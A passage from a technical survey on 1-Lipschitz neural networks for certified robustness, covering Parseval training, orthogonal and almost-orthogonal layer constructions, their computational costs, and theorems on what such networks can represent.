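A second step gives 0.9954 and a third 0.99997. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = ½ the step is the first-order form of Björck orthogonalization, an established method for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. The method converges only from a suitable starting matrix. A singular value of 0 stays at 0, and one of 2.5 goes to −4.06 and then diverges, so users first rescale the matrix to a norm of at most 1.

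On CIFAR, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003, chosen by validation accuracy. With this value, one Parseval step moves a singular value of 0.8 to only 0.80009. Near 1, each step removes 0.06% of the remaining deviation, so halving a deviation takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through CIFAR-10. The classification loss also changes the weights and can offset these small corrections. At a singular value of 1.14, the Parseval step reduces the value by just 0.0001, which a steady gradient component of 0.001 cancels at the initial learning rate of 0.1. If the largest singular value in each of ten layers stays at 1.14, the layerwise Lipschitz bound is more than 3.5.

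In practice the drift may have been small. Histograms for a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 show singular values tightly clustered around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread. But this clustering does not guarantee an upper bound, and Brau and colleagues conclude that taking so few steps gives up the strict bound. Luo and colleagues write that the penalty ensures a norm of at most 1, which is true only if the penalty reaches zero.

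Raising small singular values also helps because it stops the layers from discarding directions. In the fourth layer of their fully connected network, Cisse and colleagues found that it took 56% of the dimensions to account for 99% of the variation in the activations with Parseval training, compared with 0.5% with weight decay.

### Convolutions, residual sums and the last layer

Orthonormal rows in the reshaped kernel do not make a convolution 1-Lipschitz, because its windows overlap. In a one-dimensional convolution of width 2k + 1, the overlap can multiply the Lipschitz constant by up to √(2k + 1), so Cisse and colleagues multiply the output by 1/√(2k + 1), which is 0.577 for a width of 3. For a 3 by 3 kernel on an image, the corresponding scaling factor is ⅓.

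This rescaling keeps the Lipschitz bound valid but can shrink distances more than necessary. For example, a kernel of width 3 that only copies the middle value preserves every distance before the rescaling, but shrinks every distance by a factor of √3 afterwards.

In residual blocks, Cisse and colleagues replace the sum x + g(x) with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1. If the branch g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average. This removes the per-block doubling that inflated the bound for ResNet50. Gradient descent updates the two weights, and after each update the training algorithm replaces them with the nearest pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, (0.9, 0.5) adds up to 1.4, so the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from each weight to get (0.7, 0.3).

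Cisse and colleagues apply only weight decay to the last layer, not the Parseval constraint, reasoning that its norm then sets the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Even if every hidden layer were exactly 1-Lipschitz, the network's Lipschitz bound would equal the norm of the last layer, which training doesn't hold to a set value. They report no certified radii.

### How much robustness Parseval training added

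Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They measured the size of the perturbation δ relative to the image x by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. At a ratio of 40, the norm of the perturbation is 1% of the image's, and at 33 it is 2.2%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

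| Dataset | Training examples | Network | No attack | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Standard | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half adversarial | Standard | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half adversarial | Parseval | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | Standard | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
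| CIFAR-100 | Clean | Parseval | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Half adversarial | Standard | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Half adversarial | Parseval | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks were more accurate in every column, including on clean images. The largest gain was nearly 11 points, on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40. So a loose constraint on the hidden layers did not reduce accuracy in these experiments.

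Adversarial training alone improved accuracy more than Parseval training alone at both attack strengths, and combining the two gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the combination made almost no difference under attack compared with adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, it gained two points at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 but lost twelve at 33. A variant with the Parseval step but ordinary residual sums scored 52.60 at 33, which suggests that the weighted average used in place of those sums caused the loss. This explanation is tentative because Cisse and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

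In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) judged from these published results that the constraint had made networks "negligibly more resistant to attacks". They observed that, as attacks grew stronger, the constrained networks lost accuracy at much the same rate as a standard network.

The robustness gain from Parseval training looks small when expressed as a distance, though it is not negligible on CIFAR-100. By interpolation between the attack strengths that Cisse and colleagues tested, the Parseval network at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 tolerates a perturbation about 1.4 times as long as the standard network does at the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and about 1.6 times as long on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lets the standard network tolerate a perturbation about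 3.7 times as long at a ratio of 33.

All of these figures are probably too favourable, because the attack was weak. A single step uses only the slope at the original image, so it can miss a function that is flat there but steep a short distance away, like the one-input example at x = 0. It also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits an ℓ∞ limit. The Parseval constraint concerns the ℓ2 norm, and a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length concentrated on the most sensitive pixels could do more damage. The comparison with adversarial training is also biased, because Cisse and colleagues tested those networks with the same single-step method that had generated their training examples.

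## Orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers

Parseval training pulls a layer's spectral norm towards 1 but does not guarantee that it gets there. A parameterised layer guarantees a norm of at most 1 by applying W = Φ(θ), where θ is an unconstrained matrix and Φ is a fixed formula whose output never exceeds that limit. Gradients pass through Φ, so ordinary gradient descent can train θ. With 1-Lipschitz activations between them, such layers keep the layerwise bound at or below 1 throughout training.

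### What orthogonality adds

A spectral norm of 1 makes the bound valid but not tight. Suppose each of ten layers has norm 1 but scales some direction by 0.8, and these directions line up. A change in that direction reaches the output at 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its original size. The certificate still uses a Lipschitz bound of 1, so it understates the distance to the boundary about ninefold.

A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the linear part of the network preserves length in every direction and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each weight matrix's transpose, which is also orthogonal, so the gradient keeps its length at any depth. If each layer instead scaled the gradient by 0.8, 50 layers would reduce it to 0.0014% of its original length. The activations must also preserve length, so most of these networks replace ReLU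 with MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs without discarding any.

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve the length of every input vector. At best, its rows are orthonormal, so it preserves the length of vectors in their span and shrinks all others.

### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. In two dimensions, A = [0, −a ; a, 0] for some number a.

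The Cayley transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For a = ½, the first factor is [1, ½ ; −½, 1] and the second is [0.8, 0.4 ; −0.4, 0.8]. Their product is

Q = [0.6, 0.8 ; −0.8, 0.6]

Both columns of Q have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their dot product is 0. The determinant is 1, so Q is a rotation, by 53° clockwise. The angle increases with a, but no finite a gives a half turn.

The exponential is the series I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … In two dimensions A² = −a²I, so the even terms add up to cos a and the odd terms to sin a:

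exp(A) = [cos a, −sin a ; sin a, cos a]

For a = ½ this is [0.878, −0.479 ; 0.479, 0.878], a rotation by half a radian, or 29°, anticlockwise. Software has to cut the series off, and the cutoff affects how much the matrix changes the lengths of vectors. For a = 1, stopping after A² multiplies every vector's length by 1.118, stopping after A³ by 0.972, and stopping after A⁴ by 0.994.

Björck iteration, which the Parseval step resembles, gives an orthogonal matrix if it runs long enough. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, say it needs 12 to 25 iterations. Small singular values take the longest, because each iteration multiplies them by only about 1.5. One that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.9996 after 14 iterations. In exact arithmetic, stopping early still keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz, because each iteration maps any singular value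 between 0 and √3 to at most 1, but the layer may shrink some directions.

LOT, a 2022 method, seeks the same nearest orthogonal matrix using the formula θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), and computes the inverse square root by Newton iteration. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that this iteration can fail. When they started from standard random weights instead of the identity, the layers were not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

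Their own construction, the block reflector or BRO, needs no iteration. The free parameter V is a tall matrix with m rows and n independent columns, and the layer applies

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the span of V's columns, so P² = P. If W = I − 2P, then W² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Because W is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. It reverses every vector in the span and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged. For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, W is [0, −1 ; −1, 0], which sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

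The formula only requires inverting an n by n matrix, and Lai and colleagues set n to between an eighth and a half of m. A square V would be useless because W would always be −I. One BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. For example, it cannot represent a quarter turn because W is symmetric, though two reflections in a row can produce one.

### Layers that may shrink some directions

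Almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, give up exact orthogonality for a cheaper formula. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert introduced them in 2022. They multiply a free matrix P by a diagonal matrix D with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

To see why PD has norm at most 1, let S be the diagonal matrix of the row sums of |PᵀP|. Each diagonal entry of S − PᵀP is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues. So ‖Pv‖² ≤ vᵀSv for every v, and setting v = Du gives ‖PDu‖² ≤ ‖u‖².

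AOL rescales each column of the weight matrix P separately, so it turns diag(2, ½) into the identity, whereas spectral normalization gives diag(1, ¼). If the columns of P are not perpendicular, the rescaled matrix PD still shrinks some inputs. For P = [1, 1 ; 0, 1], the singular values of PD are 1 and 0.41.

The convex potential layer, or CPL, is a residual block that avoids the usual penalty for adding two branches:

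f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b)

The block is 1-Lipschitz, although the triangle inequality only gives a bound of 3 because the branch can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2. For any two inputs, the change in ReLU's output is the change in its input multiplied by a diagonal matrix E with entries between 0 and 1. The block's output therefore changes by (I − 2WᵀEW/‖W‖²) times the change in the block's input. The eigenvalues of WᵀEW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the whole matrix lie between −1 and 1, which gives the bound of 1. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0.

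CPL needs ‖W‖, and power iteration can underestimate it. SLL, a layer from 2023, replaces the norm with row sums like AOL's:

f(x) = x − 2W·T⁻¹·ReLU(Wᵀx + b), with Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ

The positive numbers q are learned along with W. A further design, the Sandwich layer, satisfies the LipSDP condition by construction.

The case for exact orthogonality is stronger in theory than in experiments. Gradients could fade in a deep stack of layers that shrink them, but *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) looked for this disadvantage in AOL, CPL and SLL and found no evidence of it. A likely reason is that training removes most of the shrinkage. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that all three kinds of layer end up nearly orthogonal in experiments.

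### Convolutions

As in Parseval training, an orthogonal reshaped kernel does not make the convolution orthogonal, because the windows overlap. Designers get around this either by constructing a small kernel that is orthogonal as a convolution or by working on the separate matrices that the Fourier transform produces.

BCOP, which Qiyang Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds the kernel from smaller pieces. The basic piece covers two neighbouring pixels. Take a symmetric matrix N with N² = N, and let the output at position i be

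N·xᵢ + (I − N)·xᵢ₊₁

The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. On an image whose edges wrap around, every pixel contributes its N part to one output and its I − N part to another, so the total squared length stays the same. The piece moves some combinations of channels by one pixel and leaves the rest in place. To make a k by k kernel, BCOP merges k − 1 horizontal pieces, k − 1 vertical pieces and one orthogonal 1 by 1 kernel. It computes the 2k − 1 matrices for these by Björck iteration. Some orthogonal convolutions are not products of this kind, so BCOP cannot represent them.

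Skew orthogonal convolution, or SOC, uses the exponential. It makes the kernel L skew-symmetric as a convolution and computes

x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2! + …

Prach and colleagues describe the original version as using 5 terms in training and 12 at test time, after scaling L to norm 1. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cutting off the series can produce layers with a constant above 1. Boissin and colleagues point out that the proofs for SOC assume wrap-around edges while the code pads with zeros, and they say the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. For the full series, however, this mismatch is harmless. Zero padding keeps only the rows and columns of the convolution matrix that belong to the image, and a skew-symmetric matrix cut down this way is still skew-symmetric, so its exponential is still orthogonal.

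The Fourier route can apply any of the dense formulas (Cayley, LOT or BRO) to the complex matrix at each frequency, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. The resulting convolution is exactly orthogonal, but its kernel generally covers the whole image. The layer therefore transforms the input once, multiplies in the Fourier domain, and applies one inverse transform to get the output. The number of matrices grows with image size, from 1,024 at 32 by 32 pixels to 50,176 at 224 by 224, though about half are redundant for real inputs.

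Wrap-around edges also mix the left side of an image with the right. To reduce this, Lai and colleagues add a border of zeros before the transform and usually crop the result afterwards. Cropping can slightly reduce the output's norm, so the cropped layer is 1-Lipschitz but not quite orthogonal.

Strides, which reduce an image's resolution, cause another difficulty. Most methods imitate a stride of s by folding each s by s block of pixels into extra channels, which multiplies the number of channels by s². The computation needed for orthogonalizing grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it increases by a factor of s⁶, or 64 for a stride of 2. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), by the group behind Orthogonium, introduces AOC, which needs less computation. When the stride equals the kernel width, the windows do not overlap,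 so the convolution is orthogonal if the kernel, reshaped into a matrix, is orthogonal. To get a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2, AOC merges a 2 by 2 BCOP kernel with a 2 by 2 non-overlapping kernel.

After training, the weights no longer change, so the software can compute Φ(θ) once and store it. AOL and BCOP then run exactly as fast as an ordinary convolution. CPL and SLL still apply two convolutions per layer. Fourier layers can store their matrices but must still transform every input. SOC originally repeated its series for each input, and Brau and colleagues still list it as impossible to cache. Boissin and colleagues avoid this by merging the powers of the kernel into one explicit kernel, once per update. The merged kernel is large, since the fourth power of a 3 by 3 kernel covers 9 by 9 pixels, so the gain in speed is limited. The larger benefit is lower memory use, because training no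 longer stores an intermediate image for every term.

### Optimising directly on the orthogonal matrices

All these constructions evaluate Φ and differentiate through it at every training step. Hu and colleagues drop Φ from their LipNeXt network and instead use an optimiser that keeps each weight matrix X orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step X − ηG would leave the set of orthogonal matrices. They first project the gradient:

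g = G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2

This removes the part of the step that would stretch X and keeps the part that rotates it. The matrix A = Xᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and apart from a constant factor in the step size the update is

X ← X·exp(−ηA)

For X = I and G = [1, 2 ; 0, 1], the projection removes the symmetric part [1, 1 ; 1, 1] and leaves A = [0, 1 ; −1, 0]. With step size η = 0.01, the update rotates X by 0.01 radians.

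Hu and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can break the skew-symmetry. An implementation therefore has to take the skew-symmetric part again before the exponential. The paper's update formula includes this step, but its pseudocode omits it.

Because each update is small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. If the Frobenius norm of the update is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops at the square, which can stretch a vector by at most two parts in ten million. It adds the cube for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth power for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only beyond that. A parameterised layer cannot use this truncation, because its exponential produces the whole matrix rather than a small change to it.

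Small errors still accumulate, and rounding adds to them. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of each epoch and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also stabilizes training by periodically returning to an earlier X and applying half of the updates accumulated since then. Removing either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 by less than one percentage point. The projection also matters for certification, because a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 is exact only for weights that have just been projected.

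This kind of optimisation works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt doesn't use convolutions. It mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaving the other three quarters in place. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift with a possible change of sign.

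The one-dimensional case shows why. A linear map that preserves distances also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular. Suppose the kernel's first and last non-zero weights are d pixels apart, with d > 0. Two images with one bright pixel each, at positions d apart, are perpendicular. The convolution turns them into two copies of the kernel that overlap only where the last non-zero weight of one meets the first non-zero weight of the other. The product of these weights is not zero, so the outputs are not perpendicular. Therefore d must be 0, which means the kernel has only one non-zero weight. The argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) preserves distances even though it has three non-zero weights.

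The theorem requires shifts only for filters that treat each channel separately. Filters that mix channels have more freedom, as BCOP shows. LipNeXt regains some of this freedom by rotating the channels with an orthogonal matrix R before the shift and rotating them back afterwards. The combined operation Rᵀ·shift·R moves some combinations of channels and leaves others in place, as BCOP's two-pixel piece does. The block also includes a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 23 points without the shifts. It fell by 6 points when every channel was shifted, possibly because the network lost information about where features had been.

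On one machine with eight H100 processors, a billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes to train for one ImageNet epoch, while BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network of BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. LiResNet, which estimates layer norms by power iteration, sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic.

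### Memory, speed and training time

Prach and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of the constructions. They tested seven in the same convolutional architecture, at four sizes from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and trained each for the same time on one A100 GPU. The table shows the leading terms of each method's complexity for c channels, images s pixels wide, kernels k pixels wide and t iterations. It also shows each method's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 after 24 hours of training.

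| Method | Cost of computing the weights | Work per input, weights stored | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | c³k⁴ | One convolution | 61.5 |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | One convolution | 61.5 |
| Cayley | s²c³ | Fourier transforms and matrix products | 61.1 |
| LOT | 4s²c³t | Fourier transforms and matrix products | 64.6 |
| CPL | s²c²k² | Two convolutions | 65.2 |
| SLL | c³k⁴ | Two convolutions | 62.8 |
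| SOC | c²k²t | Several convolutions | 66.3 |

Doubling the number of channels, c, multiplies the computation in an ordinary convolution by four, but multiplies any c³ term by eight. For Cayley and LOT, the c³ term also grows with the number of pixels. In the timings, CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC took about three times as long, while BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer. The largest LOT model did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Under a fixed time limit, the second-largest size usually did best, since larger models complete fewer epochs.

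Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for most purposes, SOC when computing time is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast. CPL also did best on larger photographs, though one CPL model failed with numerical errors.

Later work has reduced some of this computation. Boissin and colleagues report that AOC takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet with 256 images per update, so BCOP's slow training is no longer a reason to avoid the approach. Their version of SOC computes the exponential once per update instead of once per image, though it must still apply the resulting kernel to every image. BRO reduces the Cayley method's weight computation to a fraction that depends on n, but the amount of computation still grows with the image's area.

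The ranking by accuracy has also proved unstable. Hu and colleagues quote results from Lai and colleagues for six constructions in similar networks, trained with extra synthetic images. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, all six scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. Cayley, which ranked last in 2024, scored 77.7%, ahead of LOT and SLL. Because these differences are so small, speed, memory and support for strides are better reasons to choose a construction than the accuracies in the table.

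An implementation can violate the Lipschitz bound that its formula guarantees. Boissin and colleagues test each convolution by writing out its full matrix for 8 by 8 images and computing the singular values, and they test activations through their Jacobians. They found that the published code for one popular activation, Householder, omitted a factor of 1/√2 and so had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the layerwise bound would be 32, and radii computed with a bound of 1 would be unproven. Even correct layers meet their bound only to within a tolerance, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.005 in these tests. Thirty layers that each exceeded 1 by 0.005 would have a combined bound of 1.16, so a strict certificate has to divide the radius by the product of the layers' verified bounds.

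## What a global constraint stops a network from representing

A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers can compute only 1-Lipschitz functions. No choice of such layers can produce x², whose slope has no upper limit, or any function that jumps. A particular layer design may also be unable to produce some 1-Lipschitz functions. That limit comes from the design rather than the constraint, and a better design may recover the missing functions.

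### The absolute value

The function |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weights into the hidden layer are (1, −1) and the weights out of it are (1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the layerwise bound is 2. Scaling each layer down to norm 1 reduces the function to ½|x|.

No other choice of weights gives a larger multiple of |x| with one hidden ReLU layer. Let the weights into the hidden units be aᵢ and the weights out of them cᵢ. As x increases, each unit switches on or off at most once, which changes the slope of the output by |aᵢcᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all the changes together come to at most

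Σ|aᵢcᵢ| ≤ ‖a‖·‖c‖ ≤ 1

The slope of s·|x| changes by 2s at zero, so s is at most ½.

A network that sorts pairs of activations can represent |x| exactly with weight vectors of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting puts the larger value first to give (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and an output layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. The residual CPL block from the previous section can also represent |x|, even though it uses ReLU, because x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x| and the next layer can reverse the sign.

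### What plain ReLU networks lose

Without a norm constraint, a ReLU network can represent any piecewise linear function of d inputs with a depth of at most ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉, which is 12 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) cites this result from 2018. ReLU restricts what the network can represent only when each layer's norm counts towards the Lipschitz bound.

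Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, based an objection to layerwise bounds on this. They worked in the ℓ∞ norm, where a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For a function of one variable, they added up the sizes of all the changes in its slope and the size of its slope at each far end. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for a straight line of slope 1, and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. Applying ReLU never raises the total, and neither does taking a weighted sum if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The total for a ReLU network with layerwise bound k is therefore at most 2k along any line through the input space, scaled to unit speed in ℓ∞.

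So |x| needs a bound of at least 2, and functions with more corners need larger bounds. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten corners has a score of 22, so its layerwise bound is at least 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. A certificate based on that bound would cover at most one eleventh of the radius that the true constant would justify.

Huster and colleagues also claimed a limit in ℓ2, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That inequality is false, because the column (1, 1) has ℓ∞ norm 1 and spectral norm √2. Even if it were true, the class of networks with a given ℓ2 bound would be larger than the class with the same ℓ∞ bound, so a limit on the ℓ∞ class would not carry over.

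Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved the ℓ2 result in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Their theorem applies to a plain stack of layers with a single output, where every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation is elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function.

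The proof works backwards through the network. No layer can increase the gradient's length, so the length must stay 1 at every step. The last activation layer multiplies each component of the gradient by a slope between 0 and 1, so the length stays 1 only if that slope is 1 almost everywhere for every unit the output depends on. Those units are therefore linear, so the last two linear layers merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before.

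The absolute value is not linear, and its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at zero, so no such ReLU network can compute it exactly at any depth. The theorem still allows close approximation, and a deep network can achieve this on a bounded interval by folding the number line in a plane. The two halves of the line start out pointing in opposite directions from zero. Each ReLU layer rotates the plane and clips one coordinate at zero, which projects everything onto a half-plane. (A large offset keeps the other coordinate positive, so the ReLU doesn't clip it.) If the negative half of the line lies outside the half-plane by an angle of 180°/n, the projection turns it by that angle and shortens it by a factor of cos(180°/n), while the positive half stays the same. After n such layers, the negative half lies on top of the positive half, and the network outputs x for positive x and cos(180°/n)ⁿ·|x|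 for negative x. The factor cos(180°/n)ⁿ is 0.61 for ten layers and 0.95 for a hundred.

Depth therefore helps, but slowly, as Anil and colleagues also found in their experiments. They used the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the largest gap possible between a 1-Lipschitz function's average over one and its average over the other. They chose pairs of distributions for which the best function is a cone of slope 1 and the gap is exactly 1. The gap that a trained network achieves then measures how well it approximates the cone.

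| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout (keeps the largest value in each group) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin (sorts pairs) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort (sorts the whole layer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A cone is an extreme case, because few classifiers need a slope of exactly 1 everywhere. A milder form of the effect appeared on MNIST digits. With orthonormal weights scaled to allow a Lipschitz constant of 10, the largest Jacobian norm a ReLU network reached on the training data was about 8. A sorting network came much nearer to the limit. Tighter constraints also left more ReLU units on for every training image, up to about 10% of them, and those units acted linearly on that data.

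### Density theorems for sorting and residual networks

An architecture that can compute |x| may still be unable to compute other 1-Lipschitz functions. It has the stronger property of density if, for any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance, some network with that architecture stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set.

Anil and colleagues proved it for GroupSort networks, whose activation divides the units into groups and sorts each group. (MaxMin is the version with groups of two.) They adapted a classical theorem of Stone and Weierstrass. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output is dense if it meets two conditions:

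- For any two inputs, and any two target values no further apart than the inputs are, some member of the family takes those values there.
- Whenever f and g belong to the family, so do max(f, g) and min(f, g).

A single linear layer satisfies the first condition. To satisfy the second, we can place the networks for f and g side by side, sort their two outputs, and keep the larger or the smaller.

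Placing the networks for f and g side by side can violate a limit on the spectral norm. Stacking their first layers gives a matrix that contains the rows of both. Its ℓ∞ norm is no larger than before, but its spectral norm can rise from 1 to √2, for instance if both first layers are the same single row. The theorem therefore limits every layer after the first by its ℓ∞ norm. The first layer may take inputs measured in ℓ2, in which case each of its rows must have Euclidean length at most 1. So the theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but not the networks of the previous section, which limit every layer by its spectral norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether those networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though they had found none that such a network failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues also caution that the result does not carry over immediately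 from ℓ∞ to ℓ2.

Anil and colleagues proved that requiring orthogonal layers does not further limit which functions a network can represent among those whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. If a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 computes such a function, raising all the singular values of every weight matrix to 1 leaves the function unchanged.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, obtained density with ReLU by using residual blocks of the CPL type. A block of this kind can sort. With the weight row W = (−1, 1)/√2, it turns a pair (f, g) into

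(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g))

For the pair (2, 5), the difference is 3 and the result is (5, 2). The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies to plain stacks and this block adds its input to its branch.

Murari and colleagues' first density theorem allows any width and depth and leaves the norm of the first matrix free. Every network in the family is 1-Lipschitz as a whole, but checking each layer separately cannot verify this. Murari and colleagues acknowledge that this causes problems in practice, and suggest penalising the network's Lipschitz constant during training, which would give up the guarantee. Their second theorem avoids the problem by using networks with norm-constrained linear maps between the residual blocks. Every layer then satisfies a simple constraint, and the networks are dense even at a fixed width. Huster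 and colleagues' 2018 objection therefore applies to plain ReLU networks and not to layerwise bounds in general. They had themselves called for a family of networks that could represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound.

### Several outputs

These theorems concern functions with one output, but a classifier outputs one score per class. The theorems extend easily to vector outputs when inputs and outputs are both measured in ℓ∞, because a vector of scores is then 1-Lipschitz exactly when each score is. Anil and colleagues prove density in that case.

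The proof fails in ℓ2 because taking the larger of two functions' values for each score can increase the Lipschitz constant. For example, (x, 0) and (0, x) are both 1-Lipschitz functions of x, but their elementwise maximum is (x, x) for positive x, which has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Murari and colleagues announce an extension of their density result to functions with several outputs, but Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, the general case is unknown, so it is safer to treat the question as unsettled.

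The practical consequences are modest because a designer can train a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class. A perturbation δ then changes each score by at most ‖δ‖ and the margin M by at most 2‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore M/2, 29% smaller than the M/√2 certified when the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz.

### Boolean functions and the ℓ∞ norm

In ℓ2, absolute values can do the work of sorting. The larger of two numbers is

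max(x, y) = ½(x + y) + ½|x − y|

and an orthogonal matrix before and after the absolute values produces this without raising any spectral norm. In ℓ∞, the last step has to add two hidden units with weights (1, 1), a row whose norm is 2.

Bohang Zhang and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) that this obstacle is fundamental. Their result covers networks in which every layer has ℓ∞ norm at most 1 and every activation is 1-Lipschitz and acts on one unit at a time. The activation need not be ReLU or even increasing. They treated Boolean functions as small classification problems whose inputs are the corners of a cube.

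The OR function shows why such networks fail. Its output is "false" when all d inputs are 0 and "true" when any input is 1. For any unit in the network, we can add up the d absolute differences between its value at the all-zero corner and its value at each corner where a single input is 1. For an input unit the total is 1, because it changes at only one of those corners. A weighted sum whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1 cannot have a total larger than the largest total among the units it combines, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase any of the differences. So the output's total is also at most 1.

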